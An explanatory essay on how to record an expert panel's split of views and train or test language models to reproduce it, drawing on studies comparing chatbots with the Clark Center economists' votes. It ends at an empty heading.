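Even a perfectly representative panel of economists may be the wrong panel for some questions. The Clark Center's *Chad Syverson* page, which lists one economist's votes, shows that the centre has asked its panel whether business ties between the United States, Russia and Ukraine would make a peace agreement more stable. It has also asked whether seizing Russian assets would increase Western voters' support for Ukraine, and whether tax credits for kidney donors would save thousands of lives. Economists know something relevant to each question, but scholars of war, opinion researchers and transplant doctors know relevant things that few economists do.

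Syverson acknowledged this kind of limit on a question about losing health insurance, saying the comment was based on a "somewhat distant reading" of the evidence on health. A model trained only on the vote would learn to treat Syverson's vote like a health economist's.

Splitting the question helps here too. For the minimum wage, labour economists could estimate the change in employment, public-health researchers could estimate the effect on workers' health, and labour inspectors could estimate how many employers would break the law. Somebody still has to combine these estimates, and experts in each field tend to notice the effects they study. The developer should name the person or group who decided how to combine the answers.

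Workers and employers should also contribute. A restaurant owner knows whether the last wage rise led to shorter shifts, and a cleaner knows whether the extra pay arrived. But neither can infer the national effect from one workplace, and both have a financial interest in the outcome. Their testimony is best used as evidence that the panel must read and respond to, while people trained to estimate national employment make that estimate. Specialists with a financial interest can contribute in the same way. An industry economist may have the best data on restaurant payrolls and can supply them without having a vote.

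Testimony also matters for the value judgment, where economists have no special authority and workers and employers have a stronger claim to be heard. The Clark Center still asks economists for this kind of judgment in some of its propositions. One listed on its *US Economic Experts Panel* page is that governments should spend more on policies that limit populism, even if this increases public debt.

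A technical phrase such as "the benefits exceed the costs" can also contain an unstated value judgment. Suppose a wage rise gives low-paid workers an extra $900,000 and costs business owners $1 million. The costs exceed the benefits if a dollar counts the same for everyone. If a dollar is worth 20 percent more to a low-paid worker, the benefits come to $1.08 million and exceed the costs. An economist can explain how the conclusion depends on the weight, but elected officials or the public should choose the weight.

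Economists' recommendations are still worth considering. Economists may have noticed side effects or practical problems that the factual questions missed, and some have thought about fairness for decades. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that people trained to reason about ethics have an advantage on ethical questions. If he is right, that is a reason to invite moral philosophers, or economists who have studied ethics, and to ask them to show their reasoning, but the argument doesn't apply to everyone who can estimate an employment effect.

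### What to record about the panel

A dataset of expert answers should contain enough detail for someone else to recalculate the results under a different admission rule. For the forty economists, that means recording:

- the population that the panel is supposed to represent, the admission rule, who applied it, and how many people declined or dropped out
- each member's field, employer, place of training, practical experience, financial interests and public political roles
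- the exact wording and date of each question, who wrote it, any alternative versions, and which fields it belongs to
- every response, with "uncertain", "no opinion" and no reply kept separate, along with the member's confidence and whether the question falls within their own field
- unweighted results next to any weighted ones, with the seed questions and scores if the weights came from a test

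The record should also define vague terms. Since September 2022, the Clark Center has used "substantial" for effects large enough to matter for the behaviour involved, and "measurable" for effects whose direction is clear even if experts might differ about whether they are substantial. An economist who disagrees that a minimum-wage rise would "substantially" reduce employment may still expect some job losses. A model can't learn this difference unless the record includes the definition with the vote.

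Recording so much about forty people makes them easy to identify. Clark Center panellists vote under their own names, so being identifiable makes little difference to them. Members of an anonymous panel may answer less frankly if readers could recognize them. For such a panel, the developer can publish broad categories and let approved researchers use the full record to check how the split in answers changes with the panel's membership.

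## Training language models to express a range of views

A classifier trained on the forty economists' votes has three possible outputs, so its probabilities are easy to compare with the votes. A chatbot asked about the minimum wage draws each token from a distribution over its whole vocabulary, so its reply might begin with "Agree", "Yes" or "My answer is". The user sees only the one reply that results.

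### Three ways to read a distribution

The standard method is to read the token probabilities of lettered options. This needs only one run of the model, but companies often restrict access to the probabilities. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, note that OpenAI's interface returns only the twenty most likely tokens. Without lettered options, several tokens can stand for the same answer, so the researcher has to add up their probabilities.

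Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting the replies. If each reply is a single token and the temperature is 1, the proportion of each reply approaches that token's probability. Researchers often set the temperature below 1, which makes the model's choices more predictable. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes drawing five replies at a temperature of 0.7, or one reply to each of five wordings. Five replies are very few, because even at a temperature of 1, a model that gave "disagree" a probability of 30 percent would never answer "disagree" in 17 percent of such samples.

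In the third method, the model writes an estimate of the percentage of economists who would give each answer. These percentages are ordinary text and need not match the model's token probabilities.

The table shows how the methods could give different results for one invented chatbot. The last column is the total variation distance, which is half the Manhattan distance and equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

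| | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Distance from the economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forty economists | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0 |
| Token probabilities | 78% | 5% | 17% | 0.28 |
| Forty replies at temperature 0.7 | 87.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 0.38 |
| Stated percentages | 55% | 20% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Guessing equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.17 |

An official who saw only the sampled replies would think the proposal had hardly any opponents. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore warns researchers not to treat the three methods as interchangeable.

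### Which method comes closest to people's answers

Real chatbots show a similar pattern. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models to predict how particular groups had answered questions about politics, national values and books. The percentages the models stated had an average total variation distance of 0.23 to 0.29 from the real answers. Token probabilities, which the researchers could test on three of the models, were off by 0.46 to 0.55. Guessing that every option was equally popular would have been off by 0.36.

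For OpenAI's GPT-4, the error was 0.23 with stated percentages and 0.55 with token probabilities, so the choice of method mattered far more than the choice of model. Much of the error with token probabilities came from overconfidence. Flattening GPT-4's token probabilities with temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.27, though the same correction barely helped Llama 3. Token probabilities were badly off even when the researchers told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a flip.

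A method can do better than token probabilities and still be inaccurate. On two of the three datasets, GPT-4 was off by 0.20, compared with 0.25 for crowd workers who guessed how other groups had answered, and few people would use such guesses in place of a survey.

Meister and colleagues had models write thirty answers in one reply, which gave errors of 0.28 to 0.33, but they didn't test repeated sampling. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested it on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Stated percentages came closer than sampling to the annotators' split in 92.5 percent of 120 comparisons. But the test favoured stated percentages, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A perfect model sampled ten times with that prompt would give the majority answer every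 time. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority's answer.

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods on 32 million simulated answers to political surveys in the United States and Germany. Having the model state percentages matched groups' answers best, while making it choose a single option best predicted individuals' answers. Token probabilities depended heavily on how the options were presented. When the researchers relabelled or reversed the options, the largest models' agreement with their earlier answers was 0.27 with token probabilities and 0.60 with stated percentages, where 1 is perfect agreement. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for simulated surveys, also advises against token probabilities, but its tests seem to overlap with these.

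Even the best method leaves large errors. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the distribution of people's answers in 20 datasets. A model would score 0 for guessing that every answer was equally common and 100 for matching the real distribution exactly. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

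### Why post-training narrows the answers

Post-training can narrow a model's answers even if the annotators' preferences match the experts' views exactly. Suppose a pretrained model starts with the economists' split, p = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Annotators comparing two answers prefer "agree" to "disagree" by 20 to 12, "agree" to "uncertain" by 20 to 8, and "disagree" to "uncertain" by 12 to 8. The usual reward model turns these odds into scores, so that answer k gets a reward of log pₖ, give or take a constant. Developers then train the chatbot to maximize

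expected reward − β KL(q‖p)

where q is the chatbot's new distribution and β sets the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The best solution is

qₖ ∝ pₖ × e^(reward/β) = pₖ^(1 + 1/β)

Setting β = 0.5 cubes each share and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the token probabilities in the table (78, 5 and 17 percent). With β = 0.1, "agree" gets more than 99 percent. This happens even if nobody dislikes the minority's answer, because giving the most popular answer every time earns the most reward, and only the penalty keeps the model from doing so.

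Researchers observed the result before they could fully explain it. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues compared models' token probabilities with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) cites that work among studies showing that models reflected the views of some groups, such as wealthy and educated people, better than those of others. Durmus and colleagues found that models concentrated their probability on a few answers. According to Meister and colleagues, this was especially true of models trained with human feedback.

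*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared how closely three pretrained models and their chat versions matched target distributions of answers. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average and is zero when they match. On national survey questions, the divergence rose from 0.09 in the pretrained model to 0.27 in the chat version for Google's Gemma 3, and from 0.11 to 0.16 for Meta's Llama 3.1. The chat version was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. On tasks with many valid answers, the chat version of Gemma also repeated itself, giving only about six different valid answers in 100 attempts.

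These figures come from token probabilities, so they show that chat models sample from a narrower range, but not that they have lost the information. Hu and colleagues found that the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 when it stated percentages, while the pretrained version scored 13.3 with token probabilities. The two scores differ in method as well as model, but the chat version could evidently still describe a lot of disagreement. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved predictions on questions where most people agreed and worsened them on questions that divided people, as contested policy questions do.

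### Fine-tuning on survey distributions

One remedy is to train the model on the shares themselves. Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from US opinion surveys, with 3,229 training questions and the answers of 22 groups to each. Their procedure applies the soft-label loss to a language model:

1. Write a prompt that describes a group, such as people living in the South, and asks a survey question with lettered options.
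2. Read the model's probabilities for the letters and rescale them to sum to one.
3. Compute KL(p‖q), where p is the group's actual shares and q is the model's probabilities.
4. Adjust a small set of added weights to reduce the divergence, and repeat with other questions and groups.

The researchers started from pretrained models, which earlier work had found better at this task than chat models, and tested them on survey topics that weren't in the training data. For Llama 3 70B, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training. Across four models, the reduction was 32 to 40 percent. Gains were similar on a different organization's survey, which had its own respondents and question style.

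The training also improved predictions for groups the model hadn't seen. SubPOP contains no answers broken down by age. Yet for age groups, the training closed about 45 percent of the gap between the untrained model and the best achievable score, almost the same as for the groups in the training data. The researchers also checked that the model was using the group descriptions and not just learning how Americans answer in general. The trained model's predictions for one education level were closer to the real answers of people with similar education than to those of people with very different education. The untrained model's predictions didn't show this pattern.

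The remaining error is substantial. Two samples of the same group differ by about 0.031 through chance alone, and the 70B model's error was three times that. Adding data reduces the error slowly. A quarter of the training set produced 72 to 78 percent of the total gain, and Suh and colleagues estimate that reducing one model's error from 0.096 to 0.07 would take a dataset 25 times larger, or about 80,000 questions. The method also trains the model only to choose a letter, so it doesn't show that the model would describe the split correctly in a paragraph of advice.

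### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning covers a much wider range of tasks. Sorensen and colleagues drew on more than 40 data sources, including opinion surveys, ratings of chatbot replies, poems and random numbers. Each training example works as follows:

1. Start with a short description of the task, such as "Votes by one member of a panel of economists".
2. Add questions and answers from that source in random order.
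3. Train the model to predict each answer from everything before it, without training it to predict the description or the questions.
4. Leave out the description in a fifth of the examples, and go through the data only once.

When the model predicts an economist's first vote, it has only a description of the economist, so its best prediction is the panel's distribution of votes. After several votes against regulation, its best prediction shifts towards that economist's views. The training therefore rewards both an accurate overall distribution and sensible updating on earlier votes. Going through the data only once keeps the model from memorizing individual votes.

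On datasets that weren't used in training, the tuned models matched the target distributions better than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. They also put more than 90 percent of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50 percent for the pretrained models. For example, a pretrained model asked for a vote may write something else. On the tasks with many valid answers, the tuned Gemma gave about 40 different ones in 100 attempts.

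The tuned models improved less at following an individual. On written answers, they usually only tied with the pretrained models. Even so, Leonardelli and colleagues report that the winning system in LeWiDi-2025 began with this kind of training.

Spectrum-tuned models score lower than ordinary chat models on general tests of ability, and they often fail to follow instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that giving the best single reply may fundamentally conflict with matching a distribution. A developer could avoid the conflict by using one model to predict the experts' split and another to write the advice, though the second model would have to report the first model's predictions accurately.

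Training on more data also reduced the divergence. The average was 0.069 with all 38,800 training sequences but 0.086 with only 3,900, which was no better than the pretrained models' 0.083.

### Putting people's answers in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can put people's real answers in its prompt, but the results vary. Meister and colleagues showed models how a group had answered the five most similar questions, which improved predictions for every model except GPT-3.5. It also reduced stereotyping. Models that were told only to answer as Democrats predicted that 25 percent of Democrats would be "very likely" to read a typical book, when the real figure was 12 percent.

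Suh and colleagues also used five similar questions and saw little benefit, possibly because they required pretrained models to write their predictions in a strict format. Ni and colleagues found that five examples improved predictions about hate speech but worsened predictions about chatbot replies. Annotators had agreed on four of those examples and disagreed on one, so the prompt contained little information about how a particular group tends to split.

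In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tried showing individual people's votes to four small open-weight models, which they told to consider different perspectives. For an offensive tweet, the prompt could contain the majority answer, a list of votes such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, or the share of votes for each answer. When the prompt included examples, the models often failed to reproduce the full range of people's judgments.

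Ordinary post-training may be part of the problem. Sorensen and colleagues gave pretrained and chat models a series of examples from one source, often one person's answers, and asked them to predict the next one. The chat version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. A developer who wants to put economists' past votes in a prompt should therefore test a pretrained model as well as the latest chat model.

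### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which could let them consider why people might disagree. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight reasoning models on three sets of questions from ChaosNLI, measuring the token probabilities before and after the reasoning. The distribution moved closer to people's answers in 19 of 21 cases, but accuracy on one of the three sets fell for five of the seven models.

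The researchers then pasted one model's reasoning into another to see whether the reasoning or the model reading it determined the result. The reasoning accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in accuracy. But it accounted for only 9 to 22 percent of the variation in how closely the model's distribution of answers matched people's, while the model reading it accounted for 68 to 83 percent. If the reasoning ends with "so most economists would agree", almost any model will choose "agree", but the probability it gives to "disagree" depends mainly on the model.

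The percentages describe differences between combinations of models and texts, not the size of the improvement. Reasoning from almost any source brought the model's distribution of answers somewhat closer to people's. The reasoning's influence on the top answer rose sharply in the last tenth of the text, where models usually state a conclusion. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether removing the conclusion would preserve more of the disagreement.

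Ni and colleagues asked models to state percentages instead. Telling ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in about 70 percent of comparisons. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, did worse than chat models in 82 percent of comparisons on items that strongly divided people. Without examples in the prompt, these reasoning models were on average closer to people's answers on four of five datasets than chat models that answered immediately, but further away on all five than chat models told to reason. Making the reasoning models think for longer didn't consistently improve their predictions.

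The researchers read forty cases in which the two kinds of model gave different predictions. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model assumed everyone would apply the written guidelines the same way, while the chat model considered how people's backgrounds might affect their answers. The equivalent mistake on minimum wages would be to work out the best policy and then predict that most economists agreed with it.

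Other evidence suggests that reasoning adds little. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and in SimBench Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with extra reasoning and 40.8 without it. Training on real human answers can help much more. On disputed chatbot replies, a small model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on human labels was off by 0.09, while the best large model was off by 0.18. On present evidence, reasoning mainly helps a model choose its top answer. A developer who uses it should ask the model for the range of likely views before it gives any conclusion.

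### From the public to a panel of experts

Almost all these results concern the general public or crowd workers. They would transfer to a panel of forty economists only if the model had learned how economists' views differ from those of other educated people. SubPOP's success with unseen age groups is weak evidence of this, because economists may disagree with the public for technical reasons that demographic descriptions don't capture. A developer should check that the model's predictions match the panel's votes more closely when it is asked to predict economists' views than when it is asked to predict the public's.

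The panel would also have to vote on enough questions. Even decades of weekly votes would cover fewer questions than SubPOP's training set, and each question would supply one distribution instead of 22. Training on public surveys before the panel's votes might reduce the number needed, but these studies didn't test that.

The target is also less certain. If the forty economists are a random sample of a profession that splits 50, 20 and 30 percent, the total variation distance between their votes and the profession's will average about 0.09. A model that described the profession perfectly would seem wrong by that much on average, so small differences between models on a few questions would mean little. Wu and Bodhwani recommend accounting for this uncertainty in the evaluation. The uncertainty disappears if the developer only wants to predict these forty people, but the model then has to learn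 their particular views.

Finally, a fair test needs questions that the expert panel answered after the model's training data ended, because panels often publish their votes and the model may have memorized them. Ahnert and colleagues included the 2025 German election because most of their models' training data predated it.

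## How closely current models match a panel of economists

The largest comparison of language models with economists uses votes from the Clark Center's panels. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compares 15 models' answers to 885 of the center's propositions with 45,983 responses that 179 economists gave between 2011 and 2026. About 18 percent of those responses were abstentions or "no opinion", leaving roughly 43 substantive answers per proposition.

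The researchers tested three models each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", give one or two sentences of reasoning, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They set the temperature to zero so that each model would give the same answer every time, and left optional reasoning modes off.

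### Matching the leading answer

The main measure is the exact match rate, the share of propositions on which a model chose the economists' most common answer. It ranged from 45.2 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 to 64.6 percent for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 63.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.9 percent. The economists gave the most common answer 52.4 percent of the time, so 13 of the 15 models matched it more often than a typical panel member did.

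Near matches, which allow an error of one step on the scale, ranged from 78 to 97 percent. But a program that always answered "agree" would probably do well too, because about 82 percent of the economists' substantive answers were within one step of "agree".

The models used the scale very differently from the economists:

| Answer | Economists, without abstentions | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
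| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% |

Counting abstentions, the economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1 percent of the time. A model that never chooses "strongly agree" can't exactly match the panel on propositions where that is the leading answer, and many of those propositions are among the most settled. Part of the models' shortfall therefore comes from how they use the scale and is weak evidence about their economics. Coupé (2024), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeatedly gave ChatGPT questions from surveys of economists and found that the older version 3.5 had strong opinions, while GPT-4o was much closer to an average economist.

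The models also agreed with each other far more than the economists did. Two models gave the same answer 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for two economists. About half of that gap could come from the models' narrower use of the scale, because answers drawn at random in the proportions above would match 44 percent of the time for models and 28 percent for economists. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company, so a developer can't recreate the panel's disagreement by polling several companies' chatbots.

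### Looking for stronger views in the explanations

Gürdal and Torul suspect that post-training suppresses strong answers, so they also analysed the models' explanations. For each proposition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five reference statements, one justifying each possible answer. An embedding model then turned the statements and the explanations into lists of numbers, and the researchers calculated a probability for each answer k:

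πₖ ∝ exp(cos(e, rₖ) / 0.01)

Here e stands for the explanation, rₖ for the reference statement, and cos for the similarity between them. Dividing by 0.01 makes the result very sensitive to small differences in similarity. If an explanation has a similarity of 0.80 to the "agree" statement and 0.79 to the "strongly agree" statement, and is much less similar to the others, the probabilities are 73 percent for "agree" and 27 percent for "strongly agree".

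This method gave "strongly agree" an average probability of 22.3 percent, which the researchers interpret as conviction that doesn't show in the votes. A simpler explanation is that the method can't reliably tell a mild argument from a forceful one for the same conclusion. Its results, converted back into single answers, matched the panel's leading answer only 28.5 to 38.3 percent of the time. The reference statements also came from one of the tested models, which the researchers acknowledge may favour Anthropic's models. Applying the method to the economists' own comments would be a good check, since their votes are known.

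### Errors grow where economists disagree

The models did worse on recent propositions, mainly because economists were more divided or unsure about them. Gürdal and Torul measured the error on each proposition as the models' average distance, in steps on the scale, from the economists' most common answer. This error rose by 0.007 steps a year. When they controlled for the spread of the economists' votes and the share who answered "uncertain", the yearly rise shrank by about 74 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

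The time trend was small, at about 0.1 steps over 14 years. Disagreement among the economists mattered more. Error was 0.08 steps higher with an extra ten percentage points of "uncertain" answers, and 0.22 steps higher with an extra half step in the standard deviation of the votes. But the year, the standard deviation and the "uncertain" share together explained only about 9 percent of the variation in error between propositions.

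Some of this pattern comes from how answers are scored, because individual economists also match the leading answer less often when the panel is divided. Half of the forty economists agree with the minimum-wage proposal, so a randomly chosen member has a 50 percent chance of matching the leading answer. If 90 percent agreed, the chance would be 90 percent. A model that answers "disagree" on the minimum wage is scored as two steps from the leading answer, even though twelve economists also disagreed.

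A medical study examined whether such mismatches were defensible. Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026), in *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, gave four models 81 questions on which 61 to 69 breast cancer specialists had voted. The vote shares were unpublished when the models answered. The models chose the leading option 54 to 64 percent of the time, against about 30 percent for random guessing, and did better where the specialists agreed more. On 40 questions, at most two models matched the panel. An oncologist on the research team reviewed these and found gaps in the models' knowledge on 18, defensible alternatives on 14 and useful insights on 8. The review depends on one person's judgment, but it suggests that the models' answers were reasonable in over half of these mismatches.

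The bigger limitation of *Silicon Experts* is that it collected only one answer per proposition. A model may answer "agree" whether it predicts that half the economists would agree or that all of them would. The paper also asked for the model's own judgment, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model could describe the panel's views.

Every model had a lower exact match rate on propositions about what should happen than on those about what is true, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. The researchers identified the "should" propositions by keyword search, so the division is rough, but the gap is a reason for caution when asking a model for policy recommendations.

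### Did the models remember the votes?

If a model's training data included the panel's votes, its errors should jump on propositions published after the data's cutoff date. Gürdal and Torul tested this on two older models, using propositions published within 18 months of the cutoff on either side. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a jump in error of 0.213 steps (p = 0.028). The error of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku did not change significantly (an estimated fall of 0.053 steps, p = 0.664).

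They attribute the contrast to differences in how the companies build and train models. The evidence for that is weak, because a rough calculation from the p-values suggests the difference between the two jumps could be chance (p ≈ 0.09). A jump also wouldn't prove that a model had memorized votes, because the model could instead lack information about the new law or event in question. Developers have released stronger models since the study, and neither result shows how those models would do on new propositions.

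### Confidence on settled and contested questions

The models reported an average confidence of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. The researchers measured calibration by comparing stated confidence with how often answers matched the panel's leading answer. The average gap was 0.06 for GPT-5.2, 0.39 for Grok 4.1 and 0.22 for the economists. Thirteen of the 15 models had a smaller gap than the economists.

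This doesn't mean they judged their own knowledge better. An economist who opposes the minimum-wage rise with a confidence of 9 isn't predicting that most colleagues will oppose it too. The researchers found that the most confident economists often held minority views, which counts as miscalibration on this test.

The average also hides poor results on some groups of disputed propositions, mostly about finance and macroeconomics, where the models matched the leading answer less than 40 percent of the time but remained highly confident. On the most contested third of propositions, each extra point of confidence still raised the chance of a match by about 16 percentage points for Grok 4 and 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by less than one point for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the most settled third, confidence barely predicted a match for most models.

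An adviser should also become less confident when experts are divided. Among the leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell the most, by about 2.5 points for each extra step in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, compared with 0.7 points for Grok 4.1.

### Nobel laureates and market-oriented economists

Gürdal and Torul then tested which economists' votes the models matched more often, comparing economists who had answered the same proposition. Thirteen of the 15 models matched Nobel laureates significantly more often than other economists, with differences of 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points across all 15. The study also compared two schools of thought. Thirteen models matched the school it classes as market-oriented, made up of economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, more often than they matched economists in neither school.

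But many models also had a higher match rate with economists at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, the study's other school of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6's match rate was 3.8 points higher for the market-oriented group and 1.9 points higher for the other. The differences were 1.6 and 1.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1.8 and 1.9 points for GPT-5.2. The calculation also seems to count abstentions as mismatches, since it uses all 45,983 responses. If laureates and economists at these universities abstain less than others, they would match the models more often for that reason alone.

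The models' explanations leaned the other way. On 346 propositions that divided simulated versions of Daron Acemoglu and the more market-oriented John Cochrane, 14 of the 15 models were closer to Acemoglu. Other studies also find that models lean towards intervention. Chupilkin's *Left Leaning Models* (2025) found that models evaluating economic policies gave more weight to low unemployment and inequality than to growth or low inflation. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that models answered more accurately when the true answer favoured intervention, by 20 points in healthcare but much less in trade. The direction of a model's lean evidently depends on the subject and the test, so developers should measure it on the questions their adviser will be asked.

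### Models in place of political experts

Political scientists have used models in place of expert surveys. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, used them to estimate how liberal or conservative US federal agencies had seemed before the mass layoffs of 2025. Experts surveyed afterwards would already know which agencies had lost staff, but models released before the layoffs were trained without that information.

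Wu asked three open-weight models which of two agencies people perceived as more liberal, for all 7,503 pairs of 123 agencies, and repeated each comparison three times. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into scores:

log(P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)) = λᵢ − λⱼ

An agency that scores one point higher than another should be chosen as the more liberal of the two 73 percent of the time. The models' scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with ratings from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives.

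Wu proposes using models this way only when there is good reason to think the measured quality matters, and when experts could have been surveyed earlier but can't usefully be surveyed now. Wu acknowledges that models may misjudge obscure agencies, lack insiders' knowledge, and produce new measures that nobody can check.

The correlations show that models can rank agencies by their average reputation, but not that they can estimate how much experts disagree. An agency that half the executives call very liberal and half call very conservative can have the same average as one that they all call moderate. The 2014 ratings were also public, so the models may have learned from them. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) avoided this problem by using expert ratings of democracies released after its models' training data ended. It reports that the models did very well,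 but it too compared them with one combined value per rating.

### Predicting a panel's percentages

The closest test of whether models can predict how an expert panel splits comes from cybersecurity. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had six older models each simulate a group of 20 security practitioners, then compared each model's percentages with those of a real group of 20. Each model gave nearly identical percentages in ten runs, so random variation doesn't explain the differences from the real group.

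The models' percentages looked close to the practitioners' when measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most models showed large errors on the chi-square divergence, Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² / qₖ, where p is the model's distribution and q the practitioners'. Chi-square heavily penalizes overestimating a rare answer. If forty economists split 31, 8 and 1, and a model predicts 65, 20 and 15 percent, the prediction scores 0.97 on the researchers' Jensen–Shannon scale and 0.61 on their chi-square scale, where 1 is perfect on both. An official using the prediction would want to know that it implies six economists chose the rarest answer when only one did.

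The researchers also asked the models for percentages from yearly industry surveys between 2017 and 2025. The models' answers matched the surveys poorly in every year and didn't follow changes in practitioners' answers. The models were about as accurate on surveys from before their training data ended as on later ones, so memorized results don't seem to have helped.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its own answers vary, which need not resemble how much experts disagree, so it isn't a good substitute for asking the model about the panel. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) put 180 questions about the future of pathology to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 in 2024, five times each at several temperatures. The 24 human experts had reached consensus on 78 percent of the questions, and each model reached consensus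 on a higher percentage.

### A direct test

A direct test on economists would ask models to predict the panel's percentages on propositions they couldn't have seen:

1. **Choose new propositions.** Use votes published after each model's training data ended, and turn off web search. In autumn 2026 the Clark Center asked its panel about a proposed $70,000 fee for universities that recommend foreign graduates for temporary work. Recent propositions often contain links, which Gürdal and Torul excluded, so the prompt should include the necessary facts.
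2. **Ask for the split.** Have each model state the percentage of panel members who will choose each answer, using several wordings. Ask separately for its own answer, to see whether it assumes that economists agree with it.
3. **Record the predictions** before the votes appear, if the center will share its propositions early.
4. **Score the whole distribution**, and report settled and contested propositions separately.
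5. **Compare the model with simple rules**, especially one that predicts the panel's past average every time.

Asking models to state percentages is a sensible choice because it has worked well for matching the public's survey answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is closer) of 0.011 to 0.023 on a large US survey when models stated a distribution, and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers.

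The past average is harder to beat than the equal shares that *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses as a reference. In Gürdal and Torul's data, about 57 percent of substantive answers agreed to some degree, 26 percent were uncertain and 18 percent disagreed. Predicting that split for the forty economists gives a total variation distance of 0.12, compared with 0.17 for equal thirds. A model that predicts 70, 15 and 15 percent is off by 0.20, so it would do worse than the past average, which uses no information about minimum wages. But when every economist agrees with a proposition, the past average is off by 0.43, and a model that recognizes settled questions should beat it easily.

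Judging these results also requires knowing how much human panels differ from each other. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites two expert panels that answered the same questions about cybersecurity risks, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. If researchers randomly divided the forty economists in half, the two halves would differ by about 0.17 on the minimum-wage proposal. A model with an error below 0.17 would predict one half's votes better than the other half's votes would.

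Suppose a model's error is 0.03 smaller than the baseline's on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across propositions. The test would need about 90 propositions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Gürdal and Torul's sample contains a little over fifty US propositions a year, so the test would take about 20 months, or longer if propositions on the same topic produce similar errors. Researchers could start immediately with models whose training data ended two years ago, but the newest models might do better.

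## Simulating particular experts and schools of thought

Gürdal and Torul's comparison of models with Daron Acemoglu and John Cochrane depends on how faithful their simulations of the two economists were. An official might rely on simulations more directly, by asking a chatbot what Acemoglu or a monetarist would say about raising the minimum wage. (Monetarists, of whom Milton Friedman was the best known, hold that growth in the amount of money is the main cause of inflation.)

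Matching an expert's conclusion is the easiest standard to meet, and a model may do it by remembering a published answer. Predicting the expert's answer to a new question is a better test. A good simulation should also match the expert's reasons. David Autor, for example, answered "uncertain" to a question about foreign aid because he did not understand the question. A simulation that answered "uncertain" because the evidence was mixed would match his vote but not his reason.

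### From a name to a body of work

The easiest method is persona prompting, which gives the model a name or a short description, such as "You are a labour economist at MIT". The model then has only its training to draw on, so the method should work best for people who have published a lot or been widely written about.

A developer who has the person's speeches or papers can add retrieval, in which a program finds passages relevant to the new question and puts them in the prompt. If the person has answered surveys, the prompt can include those answers, which also show how the person uses the response scale. Fine-tuning needs the most text, because it continues the model's training on the person's collected work. A developer can also use annotator embeddings to predict votes, but not to write out the person's arguments.

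### The Dennett model

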